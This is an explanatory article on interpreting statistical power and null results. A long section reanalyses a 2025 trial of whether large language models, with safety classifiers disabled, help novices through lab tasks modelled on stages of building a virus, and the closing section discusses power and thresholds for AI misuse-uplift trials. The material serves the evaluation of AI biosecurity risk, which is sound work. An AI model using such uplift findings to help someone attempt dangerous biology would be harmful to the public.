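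Greenland concludes that researchers should reserve power for planning further studies. If a particular alternative matters, he advises them to report a p-value for it instead. Someone who observes a 4-point gain in the course study would report p = 0.13 for no effect and p = 0.19 for a gain of 7.5 points, so readers could see that the data are compatible with both.

### Severity: replacing the cut-off with the result

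Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, responds in *Nonsignificance Plus High Power Does Not Imply Support for the Null* (2016), an Error Statistics blog post named after Greenland's paper. She doesn't dispute his arithmetic, but blames the error on anyone who interprets power analysis in the way he criticises. High power to detect a relative risk of 2 can help to show that the true relative risk is below 2, but not that the drug has no effect.

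Mayo's own approach, called severity, is a version of power that depends on the data. Power uses the test's cut-off, while severity uses the result that the researcher observed. For the claim that the true gain is below some value E, severity is the probability that the study would have produced a larger observed gain than it did, if the true gain were E:

Severity of "the effect is below E" = Φ((E − observed effect) / standard error)

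If this probability is high, a true effect of E would usually have given a larger result, so the small observed result is good evidence that the effect is below E. Here are the figures for the course study:

| Claim | Power at that gain | Severity if observed gain is 0 | Severity if observed gain is 2 | Severity if observed gain is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain is below 3 points | 20% | 87% | 65% | 23% |
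| Gain is below 6 points | 62% | 99% | 93% | 65% |
| Gain is below 7.5 points | 81% | over 99% | 98% | 83% |
| Gain is below 10 points | 96% | over 99% | over 99% | 97% |

None of the three results is significant, so we would draw the same conclusion from each if we argued from power. Severity also depends on the observed gain. An observed gain of zero is fairly good evidence that the true gain is below 3 points, but an observed gain of 5 points is no evidence of that.

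The power column shows the severity if the observed gain were exactly at the cut-off of 5.2 points. Power is therefore the lowest severity a non-significant result can have, which makes Cohen's reasoning a worst-case version of Mayo's. In Greenland's example, the severity is 90% for the claim that the relative risk is below 2, but only about 4% for the claim that it is below 1.

Severity contains the same information as a set of confidence intervals, because the value of E at which severity reaches 97.5% is the upper end of the 95% interval. Its practical advantage is that it gives a figure for the exact effect a decision depends on, such as the school's 3 points. That figure is not the probability that the claim is true.

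### When the confidence interval does better

Most readers can get what they need from the interval alone. If the course study finds a gain of 2 points, the 95% interval runs from −3.2 to 7.2 points. The school can see that a true gain of 3 points is still quite possible and that one of 7.5 points is not well supported. Hoenig and Heisey argue that once a researcher has the interval, a power calculation adds no insight into the true effect. Colegrave and Ruxton (2003) make the same case to biologists.

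Their argument also applies to the minimum detectable effect, which researchers sometimes treat as an upper limit on the true effect after a null result. In one of Hoenig and Heisey's examples, the estimate is 2 and its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01. The study had 97.4% power to detect an effect of 4, yet 4 is inside the interval, so the data don't rule it out. vgherard (2024), in *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey*, defends the detectable effect as a decent rough guide to the uncertainty in a null result, but agrees that the interval is a better one.

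When a paper reports only that a difference was "not significant" and gives no interval, the power curve can still be used to bound the effect. A non-significant estimate is less than 1.96 standard errors from zero, and its 95% interval extends another 1.96 beyond it, so the interval can't include an effect 3.92 standard errors from zero. Power reaches 97.5% at that effect size, which is 10.4 points in the course study. A non-significant result there therefore rules out gains of 10.4 points or more. It doesn't rule out the minimum detectable effect of 7.4 points unless the observed gain was below about 2.2.

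In a very large study, arguing from power can also stop a researcher from claiming that an effect is small when the data show that it is. Suppose she plans to claim that the course adds less than 3 points if her power at 3 points is high and her result is not significant. With 6,400 students per group, her power is nearly 100%, but any observed gain above 0.52 points is significant. If she observes a gain of 0.6 points, she can't make the claim under her rule, even though the interval runs from 0.1 to 1.1 points. She could make it using an equivalence test, which compares the interval with the 3-point limit.

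Confidence intervals can also be misread. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, warn that none of these concepts has an interpretation that is at once simple, intuitive, correct and foolproof. Many researchers think a 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true effect, but the method doesn't guarantee that. Hoenig and Heisey suspect, but say they can't prove, that a half-understood interval does less damage than a half-understood test.

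Greenland would replace "underpowered" with "imprecise" once the data are in. Even a small study with little power can contribute to a meta-analysis if the researchers report its estimate and interval.

### Significant results at the low end of the curve

A significant result from a low-powered study can exaggerate the effect, which can mislead someone reading that study just as it misleads planners who rely on published effects.

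Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. They also calculate how often a significant estimate has the wrong sign, which they call a Type S error. These are the figures for the course study:

| True gain | Power | Average size of significant estimates | Exaggeration ratio | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
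|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 9% | 6.4 points | 4.3 | 7% |
| 3 points | 20% | 6.7 points | 2.2 | 0.5% |
| 4.5 points | 40% | 7.1 points | 1.6 | under 0.1% |
| 7.5 points | 81% | 8.4 points | 1.1 | under 0.1% |
| 12 points | 99% | 12.0 points | 1.0 | under 0.1% |

If the true gain is 3 points, significant estimates average about 2.2 times the truth. The average significant estimate hardly changes as the true gain rises from 1.5 to 4.5 points, so a significant estimate of about 7 points does little to distinguish between true gains in that range. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem when power is below 50%, and wrong signs when it is below 10%.

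Gelman and Carlin's main example shows that a study with thousands of participants can still be far too small. An analysis of 2,972 survey respondents found that 56% of the first-born children of the most attractive parents were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The 8-percentage-point difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015), with a standard error of about 3.3 points. But previous research on sex ratios had mostly found differences of around 1 point or less, and Gelman and Carlin expected any true difference here to be even smaller.

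If the true difference were 1 point, the study's power would be 6%. A significant estimate would have the wrong sign 19% of the time and would be about eight times too large on average. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant estimate would have the wrong sign about 40% of the time and would be 25 times too large on average. Observed power would have hidden this problem, because it is calculated from the observed difference of 8 points and comes to about 68%. It is that high only because the estimate is so large.

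Gelman and Carlin recommend calculating the exaggeration ratio for a range of effects that evidence from outside the study makes plausible. If that evidence is weak, the range should be wide. The smallest effect of interest is the wrong input for this calculation. For example, a difference of 5 points in the sex ratio might be the smallest anyone would care about, but Gelman and Carlin would not use it because an effect that large is so implausible.

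In *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”* (2025), Lakens and his co-authors argue that these calculations help neither to design a study nor to interpret its results, and that the idea of a Type S error is incoherent. ("Type M" is Gelman and Carlin's name for an error of magnitude.) Lakens prefers to teach people about inflated estimates using the critical effect size or a correction for publication bias. In a reply below the post, Gelman says he still recommends the calculations for regular use, though he rarely uses them himself because he rarely selects results by significance.

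The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results. If the researcher would have reported her estimate whatever the p-value, the estimates from repeated studies are right on average, and the exaggeration ratio describes only the significant ones. If she or a journal would have discarded a non-significant result, the ratio describes every estimate that readers see. Readers can often spot the danger by checking whether the critical effect size is larger than every plausible effect. The exaggeration ratio also indicates roughly how inflated the estimates will be, but it can't be used to correct them, because dividing an observed gain of 8 points by 2.2 would assume that the true gain is already known to be 3.

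Judged by severity, a just-significant result is better evidence that the true effect exceeds a given size when the test had less power to detect that size. Error Statistics' *How to tell what's true about power* (2017) describes the opposite belief as common. Suppose the course study observes a gain of 5.2 points. If the true gain were 3 points, the study would give a smaller result 80% of the time, so the claim that the gain exceeds 3 points has a severity of 80%. If the study had less power at 3 points, the severity would be higher. This reasoning is correct for one result taken at face value. It can seem to conflict with Gelman and Carlin's argument, but they add outside evidence that the effect is small and allow for the selection of significant results. A reader with good reason to believe that the effect is small and that significant results were selected should expect the estimate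 to shrink in a replication.

### What to report

The two main guidelines for reporting sample size calculations in medical research are SPIRIT, for the protocols of randomised trials, and CONSORT, for the reports of their results. Both have 2025 editions, and the *CONSORT 2025 statement* says that researchers should no longer use the 2010 version. Item 16a of CONSORT and item 19 of SPIRIT have the same wording: "How sample size was determined, including all assumptions supporting the sample size calculation".

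The table lists what a reader needs to use a power curve after the study and compares this with the advice on those two items in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* and *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*.

| What to report | Example from the course study | Covered by the two items? |
|---|---|---|
| Design, primary outcome and group sizes | 64 students per group, exam score | Yes |
| Test and alpha | Two-sided 5% test of the difference in means | Yes |
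| Baseline rate or standard deviation, with its source | 15 points, from last year's exam | Yes |
| Planning value and the reason for it | 7.5 points, the average gain in earlier evaluations | Yes |
| Range of effects that matter or are plausible | 0 to 12 points, with 3 as the smallest of interest | No |
| Power across that range, as a curve or short table | 20% at 3 points, 40% at 4.5, 81% at 7.5 | Only at the planning value |
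| Changes from the plan, with reasons | None | Yes, in CONSORT |
| Estimate and confidence interval | 2.0 points (−3.2 to 7.2) | No, these belong with the results |

Both guidelines include a checklist from DELTA2, under which researchers should give details of "any assessment" of how sensitive the sample size is to its inputs. A team that made no assessment therefore complies without reporting anything. Neither guideline requires a power curve, although three or four extra numbers in the methods section would be enough to show one.

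Many protocols don't meet even the existing items. The SPIRIT document cites two reviews of protocols from 2016, in which 99% gave a sample size, but only 57% in one review and 78% in the other gave the assumed outcome values. Without those values, a reader can't draw the power curve. The document also warns that planners tend to inflate the target difference and underestimate the standard deviation, which leaves trials with less power than intended. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* has a similar checklist for education researchers, who should also state whether they chose the sample size to detect an effect or to estimate one precisely.

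An example in the CONSORT document shows how to report a change in target sample size. A trial of hip treatments was designed to detect a difference of 9 points, assuming a standard deviation of 14. Partway through, a planned check found that the standard deviation was 18, so the researchers raised the target from 120 participants to 214, allowing for a 20% loss to follow-up. By the general formula, keeping the original 120 would have given about 69% power instead of the intended 90%. Readers can check this because the report gives both standard deviations and both sample sizes.

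If the baseline rate or standard deviation differs from the planned value and it is too late to change the sample size, the researchers should still report the original power curve. They can add a second, clearly labeled curve based on the observed value. The second curve is useful for planning the next study, especially when success rates are low, as in the 2025 wet-lab trial of AI help for novices. To interpret the current result, readers should use the interval, which already reflects the observed variation.

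Researchers should leave out observed power, which is power calculated after a study from its own results. According to the CONSORT document, calculating it for a trial, for example as a pretext to explain non-significant findings, has "no value" and may mislead readers.

### A model paragraph for a null result

Suppose the course study observes a gain of 2 points. The researchers could write:

> We randomly assigned 64 students to the course and 64 to no course, and compared their mean exam scores with a two-sided test at the 5% level. We planned to detect a gain of 7.5 points, the average in earlier evaluations of similar courses, and assumed a standard deviation of 15 points, based on last year's exam. Under these assumptions, the study had 81% power for a gain of 7.5 points, 40% for 4.5 points and 20% for 3 points, the smallest gain that would justify buying the course. All the students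 took the exam, the standard deviation was 15 points, and we followed the plan. Students in the course group scored 2.0 points higher on average (95% confidence interval −3.2 to 7.2, p = 0.45). This is evidence against a gain of 7.5 points or more. The result is compatible with a gain of 3 points, no effect or a small loss, so we cannot say whether the school should buy the course. A new study would need about 393 students per group for 80% power to detect a 3-point gain.

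The paragraph uses the power figures to describe the plan and bases its conclusions on the interval. It doesn't claim that the course has no effect, and it doesn't use low power to suggest that a larger study would have found one.

If the observed gain had instead been 6.5 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 11.7, p = 0.01), the researchers would need a different caution. They could write that in a study of this size, an observed gain must be at least 5.2 points to be significant, and that if the true gain were 3 points, significant estimates would average 6.7 points.

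## The 2025 wet-lab trial of AI help for novices

In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks trying to teach themselves molecular biology in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About half had only the internet, and the rest also had leading large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant difference between the groups on the main outcome. But only nine participants achieved that outcome, far fewer than the planners expected, which greatly changes the trial's power curve.

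### The plan

LLMs outperform experts on many written biology tests. Active Site, the research nonprofit that ran the trial, wanted to know whether they could also help beginners do lab work. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions for reaching it. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions. The LLM group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

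The five tasks used low-risk materials and represented stages in building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The primary outcome was success at all three.

Hong and colleagues estimated a success rate for each core task from pilot simulations and allowed for some correlation between two of the tasks. This gave expected rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the LLM group. (Recalculating from their task rates gives 39.4% for the LLM group, but the difference is too small to matter.) For 90% power with a one-sided 5% z-test, they needed about 75 people per group. They aimed for 160 in total to allow for dropout and enrolled 153 (76 in the internet group and 77 in the LLM group).

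The planned effect was large, with a risk difference of 21.6 percentage points, equivalent to a risk ratio of 2.15 or an odds ratio of 2.93. Even if the planned baseline had been right, the trial would have had only about 40% power to detect a risk ratio of 1.5.

The allowance for dropout was also weaker than it looks. The main analysis counted dropouts as failures, so they stayed in the sample and lowered the success rate in both groups. 25 participants (16%) left early or missed too many sessions. If the planned success rates were for participants who finished the trial, counting 16% of each group as failures would have reduced the power from about 91% to 84%.

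### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the trial's result: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The last column below is calculated from these forecasts using the general formula, with a one-sided 5% test and the actual group sizes.

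| Source of the assumption | Internet group | LLM group | Risk ratio | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 | 91% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.25 | 77% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.00 | 46% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.33 | 37% |

The forecasters as a whole expected a slightly larger risk ratio than the planners, but the trial had less power under their forecast because they expected a lower baseline. Under that forecast, the trial would have needed about 115 people per group for 90% power. The superforecasters and the virologists disagreed widely, but if either group had been right, the trial would probably have missed the effect. The planners could not have used these forecasts, because Active Site did not approach the institute until August 2025, when the trial was nearly over.

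All three groups of forecasters were too optimistic about the LLMs. The superforecasters came closest and the virologists were furthest off, although the groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

Overestimates like these are common. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated treatment effects on average, but the average forecast was a good predictor of the actual effect. Expertise in the field didn't make forecasts more accurate, and more confident forecasters tended to be less accurate.

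DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts before using them to design social science experiments, and planners of laboratory trials could reasonably do the same. A planner who accepted the forecasters' 12% baseline but halved their expected gain, from 15 percentage points to 7.5, would have needed about 290 people per group for 80% power, compared with 83 for the full gain. Shrinking the effect would not have corrected the baseline, however, which caused much of the trouble in this trial.

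### The result

Five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%) and four of the 77 in the LLM group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The risk difference was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The one-sided p-value was 0.76.

There were so few successes that two more in the LLM group would have raised the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

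Comparing the planned and observed rates for each task shows where the plan failed:

| Task | Internet: planned | Internet: observed | LLM: planned | LLM: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55% | 58% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18% | 85.5% | 16% |
| Producing the virus | 42% | 12% | 63% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The planners predicted the success rate for growing cells well but were far too optimistic about the other two tasks. Hong and colleagues write that success at growing cells was much higher than they had anticipated. They may mean their informal expectations, because the rate they assumed in their sample size calculation was almost exactly the rate in the internet group.

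Dropout accounts for little of the shortfall. Among people who met the attendance requirement, 7.8% of the internet group and 6.3% of the LLM group completed all three tasks.

If success at each task had been independent of the others, the observed task rates would have produced only one or two people per group who completed all three. Five people in one group and four in the other did so, which suggests that the same people tended to succeed repeatedly. This was partly by design, since participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce the virus. A planner who multiplies separate task rates can therefore underestimate a combined baseline, even though this team overestimated theirs.

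### Redrawing the curve at the observed baseline

The plan's risk difference, odds ratio and risk ratio describe the same effect at a baseline of 18.8%, but three different effects at 6.6%. The table shows the power of a trial of this size to detect each of those three effects and a few others. One column uses the general formula, which approximates the z-test in the original plan. The other adds up exact probabilities for Fisher's exact test, which the researchers used instead.

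| True effect | LLM group's success rate | Power, z-test | Power, Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | 6.6% | 5% | 2% |
| Odds ratio of 2 | 12.3% | 34% | 24% |
| Planned risk ratio (2.15) | 14.1% | 46% | 35% |
| Planned odds ratio (2.93) | 17.1% | 65% | 56% |
| Odds ratio of 3 | 17.4% | 67% | 59% |
| Planned risk difference (21.6 points) | 28.2% | 98% | 97% |

Hong and colleagues call the trial underpowered to detect significant effects. It was underpowered to detect a doubling of the success rate, but not a gain of 21.6 percentage points.

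Of the three figures for the planned effect, 98% is the least useful because it assumes the planned risk difference. To achieve that difference, the LLMs would have had to more than quadruple the success rate on tasks that turned out to be much harder than expected. The row for the planned risk ratio is more relevant to someone who expected before the trial that LLMs would roughly double novices' success. In that row, the trial had slightly less than an even chance of finding the effect, even with the z-test.

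The minimum detectable effect also rose. At the planned baseline, the z-test had 80% power to detect a risk ratio of about 1.9. At the observed baseline, the risk ratio needed for 80% power was about 3.0, which corresponds to an increase from 6.6% to 20%.

#### The switch to Fisher's exact test

The pre-registration specified a z-test. Because successes were rare, Hong and colleagues replaced it with a one-sided Fisher's exact test in their statistical analysis plan. They finalised that plan before learning which participants were in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the test to suit the result.

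The change was sensible, but it reduced power. When the true success rate is 6.6% in both groups, the nominal 5% test gives a false positive only about 2% of the time. With five successes in the internet group, the LLM group would have needed 13 for a significant result. The observed increase therefore had to be at least 2.6-fold, which is larger than the true increase the planners had expected.

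Hong and colleagues also calculated power after the trial, using the internet group's observed success rate. They found about 36% power for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. These figures aren't observed power, because the two odds ratios don't come from the trial's result.

Hong and colleagues don't say which test they assumed for these two figures. The figures are slightly higher than the 34% and 67% from the general formula, and well above the 24% and 59% for Fisher's exact test. So they are probably based on something close to the original z-test, and overstate the power of the test the researchers used. The analysis code is public, so readers could check there how the figures were calculated.

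#### How large a trial would it take?

By the general formula, the trial would have needed about 315 people per group, four times as many as it had, for 80% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 at the observed baseline. Adding a continuity correction to allow for Fisher's exact test raises this to about 350.

Even these figures are uncertain, because they treat 6.6% as the true baseline. Five successes out of 76 give a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 14.5%. By the general formula, a trial to detect an odds ratio of 2 would need about 695 people per group if the baseline were at the lower end and 165 if it were at the upper end. Still, the interval greatly improves on what was known beforehand, because it excludes both the plan's 18.8% and the virologists' 30%.

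### What the other analyses added

The primary outcome used little of the information the trial collected. Someone who grew cells successfully and then failed to assemble the DNA counted the same as someone who never started. Hong and colleagues therefore looked at several other outcomes, some chosen in advance.

| Analysis | Status | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | Pre-registered primary outcome | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
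| Individual tasks | Pre-specified secondary outcomes | No significant differences; closest was growing cells, 69% against 55% (p = 0.059) |
| Partial success on each task | Pre-registered | LLM group ahead on three of four tasks, none significant |
| Time to success | Pre-specified as exploratory | LLM group grew cells about six days sooner (p = 0.02) |
| Step-by-step progress | Exploratory | LLM group ahead at 21 of 22 steps |
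| Model pooling all five tasks | Post hoc | Risk ratio 1.42 for a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |

The result for growing cells is the best sign of a real benefit. Because more than half of the internet group succeeded, the trial had 80% power to detect an increase from 55% to about 74%, a risk ratio of only 1.3. Among participants who met the attendance requirement, 80% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 63% of the internet group, a significant difference (p = 0.025). But that analysis excludes people after randomisation, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests. I would treat the finding only as a good reason to test the same outcome again.

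#### The pooled model

Hong and colleagues built the pooled model because so few people completed the core tasks. The model is Bayesian and combines the data with initial assumptions to give a probability distribution for the effect. It accounts for differences in skill between participants. They assumed that the effects of LLM access on different tasks are related, so the estimate for each task also uses data from the others.

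The model estimates a risk ratio of 1.32 for success at all three core tasks, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (A 95% credible interval contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions are right.) On a log scale, this interval is about half as wide as the one from the core-task data alone. Narrowing it this much by recruiting more people would have taken roughly four times as many participants.

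The extra precision depends on how well success at one task predicts success at another. The estimate for the core tasks moved from 0.79 to 1.32 because the LLM group did better on other measures, such as growing cells. But Hong and colleagues' reading of the chat transcripts suggests that the benefit varied by task. The LLMs gave participants usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often gave them incorrect sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The statistical model lets effects differ between tasks, but five tasks are too few to estimate well how much they differ.

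The widely quoted ratio of 1.42 is the model's prediction for a typical task of this kind, including tasks that nobody in the trial attempted. The model gives an 85.5% probability that the true ratio for such a task is above 1. The estimate's upper limit of 2.62 matches that of the primary outcome, but the two limits apply to different quantities. A limit on the gain from one task doesn't cap the gain from a long sequence of tasks, where small advantages can multiply.

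#### Progress through the steps

The step-by-step analysis divided four of the tasks into stages and recorded how far each participant got. The LLM group was ahead at every stage except the last stage of DNA assembly. In a regression on these data, the estimated probability that LLM access helped people progress was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

An advantage at 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it would be if the steps were independent tests. The same people appear at every step, and anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a small lead at the start can show up many times. The analysis does make it more plausible that LLMs help novices get started, which is a weaker claim than that they help novices finish.

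### What the trial speaks against and what it leaves open

The trial is good evidence against a large absolute gain. The 95% interval for the risk difference ends at 6.9 percentage points, well below the 21.6 points in the plan and the 15 points that forecasters expected. The trial is also evidence against a risk ratio of 3 or more for this outcome.

The trial doesn't settle whether LLMs doubled the success rate, because the interval includes both the planned risk ratio of 2.15 and the forecasters' 2.25. The result therefore contradicts the forecasters' prediction if it is read as a difference in percentage points, but not if it is read as a ratio. The trial is also compatible with no effect, a modest benefit like the pooled model's estimate, or LLMs making novices considerably worse.

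The claim that the true risk ratio is below 2 has a severity of about 93%. This is fairly strong evidence, but it does not quite meet rule C with a threshold of 2, because the upper confidence bound at a one-sided alpha of 5% is about 2.2. The trial was poorly suited to that rule because, even if LLMs had no effect, a trial of this size with a 6.6% baseline would have only about a 30% chance of ruling out a doubling.

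We can also take the total of nine successes as given and calculate how likely a five-to-four split would be. That split is about 2.4 times as probable if LLMs have no effect as it is with an odds ratio of 2, and about six times as probable as it is with an odds ratio of 3. A reader who thought a doubling quite likely before the trial has reason to think it less likely now, but not to dismiss it.

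Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 LLMs "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". The trial supports this well if the increase is measured as a difference in percentage points, but the primary outcome doesn't justify so firm a claim about the ratio of completion rates.

A larger sample would not have removed the trial's other limits. The trial tested mid-2025 models with novices, most of whom had little practice getting technical help from an AI system. Two-fifths of the LLM group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model diagnose a failing experiment. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk.

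Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, which measured how accurately novices solved biology problems on a computer. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a blog post that compares the two studies, concludes that the cognitive barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. Both results fit that conclusion, but the laboratory trial is too imprecise to show how far physical skills lag behind. The post also describes the trial's 1.4-fold estimate as an improvement in step-by-step progress, when it is the pooled model's estimate for success at a whole task.

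### Was it worth $1.9 million?

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, argues in a post for METR, which evaluates AI systems, that the result is "very informative". His reasons are that it surprised most experts and superforecasters, and that it established how well novices do without AI, which had been a major point of disagreement.

His argument about the baseline is the stronger of the two. Before the trial, the median virologist expected 30% of the internet group to succeed and the median superforecaster expected 8%. Five successes out of 76 are enough to choose between those forecasts, but too few to measure the effect of LLMs with any precision.

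The result did surprise the forecasters, but their surprise is harder to interpret because they overestimated the baseline as well as the benefit of LLMs. Parry and colleagues also asked them for the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, accidentally or deliberately. Of the 65 who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems about right for a trial that ruled out a large absolute gain but not a doubling.

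The trial cost $1.9 million. By comparison, Righetti puts the cost of two well-known sets of biology test questions for AI systems at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. He says money is a smaller obstacle than people assume, and the main barrier is finding skilled staff. Setting up the trial took four people more than a year.

But Righetti's comparison is for a trial with about 76 people per group. The average cost was about $12,400 per participant. If costs rose in proportion, a trial with 315 people per group would cost about $7.8 million. Righetti says most of the costs are fixed, so the real figure would probably be lower, but laboratory space and staff time would still limit the trial's size.

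Righetti would like to see such trials about twice a year. Whether repeating this one at the same size would be useful depends on the expected effect. He gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect a future trial might find. At a 6.6% baseline, the z-test would have about 86% power to detect it. But after seeing the 2025 result, the forecasters expected an LLM group to reach only 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. If they are right about 2030 and the baseline stays the same, a trial of this size would have about 25% power to detect the difference, and reaching 80% power would require about 500 people per group.

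## Setting power and thresholds for human uplift trials

Anyone planning another human uplift trial has to choose an alpha, a power level and an effect size before knowing much about the effect. Two sets of recommendations from 2026 suggest defaults, one meant to keep researchers from missing a dangerous model and the other to keep them from reporting effects that aren't real.

### Which error to guard against

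In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) want trials of misuse risk to measure how much a model increases people's ability to cause harm, beyond what search engines and ordinary software already allow. They consider missing a hazardous model worse than raising a false alarm, so they ask for at least 95% power, at an alpha of 5%, to detect the smallest effect of safety concern, such as a fivefold improvement.

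*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials of AI access in any domain, whether they look for benefits or dangers. It calls for an alpha of 0.5% or less for new claims about what AI causes, but doesn't set a power level. If a field has no benchmarks for likely effects, planners should assume d = 0.3 to 0.4.

The table gives the number of people per group needed to compare two means with a two-sided test.

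| Alpha and power | d = 0.3 | d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% alpha, 80% power | 175 | 99 |
| 5% alpha, 95% power | 289 | 163 |
| 0.5% alpha, 80% power | 296 | 167 |
| 0.5% alpha, 95% power | 441 | 248 |

At d = 0.3, raising power from 80% to 95% takes 114 more people per group, and lowering alpha from 5% to 0.5% takes 121 more. The first change reduces the risk of false negatives, and the second reduces the risk of false positives.

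The best argument for the strict alpha is that it would lead a young field to accept fewer false claims. Suppose researchers test 100 claims about AI and 20 of them are true. With 80% power and a 5% alpha, they will get 16 correct positive results and 4 false ones, so a fifth of their positive findings will be wrong. With an alpha of 0.5% and samples large enough to keep 80% power, about 2% will be wrong. The real benefit could be larger, because researchers who can choose among many outcomes and analyses get false positives at a rate above alpha.

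If a planner can't recruit more people, the strict alpha reduces power. With 175 people per group, lowering alpha from 5% to 0.5% cuts power at d = 0.3 from 80% to 50%. Significant estimates also become more exaggerated, because an observed effect has to reach d = 0.30 instead of 0.21 to be significant.

That is a bad tradeoff when the trial will decide whether a company releases a model. More testing can correct a false alarm after some delay, but nobody can take back the help that a released model has already given. Vaccaro and colleagues have the better argument here. They say that safety trials should invert the usual priorities of behavioural science, yet their 95% power and 5% alpha set the same 5% risk for a false alarm when there is no effect and for a miss at the planned effect. A planner who considered a missed hazard worse would accept a higher risk of a false alarm than of a miss.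 With an alpha of 20% and 95% power, she would need 191 people per group at d = 0.3, a third fewer than the 289 in the table.

The conflict is smaller if nobody treats the p-value as a pass-or-fail result. The first guideline in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is to report exact p-values and grade the evidence as suggestive, strong or very strong. A p-value of 0.03 in a misuse trial would then be too weak to establish a scientific claim, but a company could still reasonably act on it. The document also allows a less strict alpha for direct replications and for pre-registered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. A company that repeats the same trial with each new model might qualify for the replication exception.

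### The trouble with a fivefold threshold

Vaccaro and colleagues define the uplift ratio, U, as the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. Performance can be a success rate, a score or a speed. If it is a success rate, U is an ordinary risk ratio, and the sample size depends heavily on the baseline. These are the numbers needed for 95% power to detect a fivefold increase with a two-sided 5% test:

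| Baseline rate | Rate with AI | People per group | With a correction for Fisher's exact test | Power of the uncorrected design if AI only doubles success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 466 | 519 | 24% |
| 2% | 10% | 223 | 251 | 24% |
| 5% | 25% | 76 | 90 | 22% |
| 10% | 50% | 28 | 36 | 18% |

The corrected figures are safer because the expected number of successes in the control group is below five in every uncorrected design. A fivefold increase is impossible when the baseline is above 20%.

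The last column is more worrying because it shows that a trial can meet the proposed standard and still miss a doubling about four times in five. If twice as many successful attackers would matter, five is too large to be the smallest effect of concern. Vaccaro and colleagues offer five only as an example, but planners tend to copy examples. Their own review of past trials on harmful tasks lists nine values of U, and the largest is 2.5.

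A significant result in such a trial also doesn't show that U is at least 5. Suppose 4 of 76 controls and 20 of 76 people with AI succeed. The estimate of U is 5, with a 95% interval from about 1.8 to 14. The trial has shown that AI helps, but the true ratio could easily be 2 or 10. With a 5% baseline success rate and a one-sided 5% test, a trial needs about 1,000 people per group to have 95% power to show that U exceeds 5, even if the true ratio is 8.

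Zhang and colleagues' trial of computer-based biology tasks has the same limitation. Its interval for the accuracy ratio runs from 2.63 to 6.87, so the true ratio could be above or below 5.

Ruling out a fivefold increase is a separate task from detecting one. Vaccaro and colleagues sensibly reject "no significant difference" as evidence of safety and ask for an equivalence test, but they recommend a sample size for detecting an effect. If the baseline is 5% and AI makes no difference, a trial needs about 160 people per group for a 95% chance of meeting rule C, which requires the upper confidence bound to be below 5. That is twice the number needed to detect a fivefold effect. Planners who expect to use the result as a safety claim should base their sample size on the larger number.

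Ratios are especially unstable when the control group's success rate is near zero. If nobody in the control group succeeds and at least one person with AI does, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a "novel-capability flag" that calls for the highest level of scrutiny. This makes sense if people truly can't do the task unaided, but a small trial can't establish that. Zero successes among ten people is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%. If the true rate is 5% with or without AI, a trial with ten people per group will raise the flag by chance 24% of the time.

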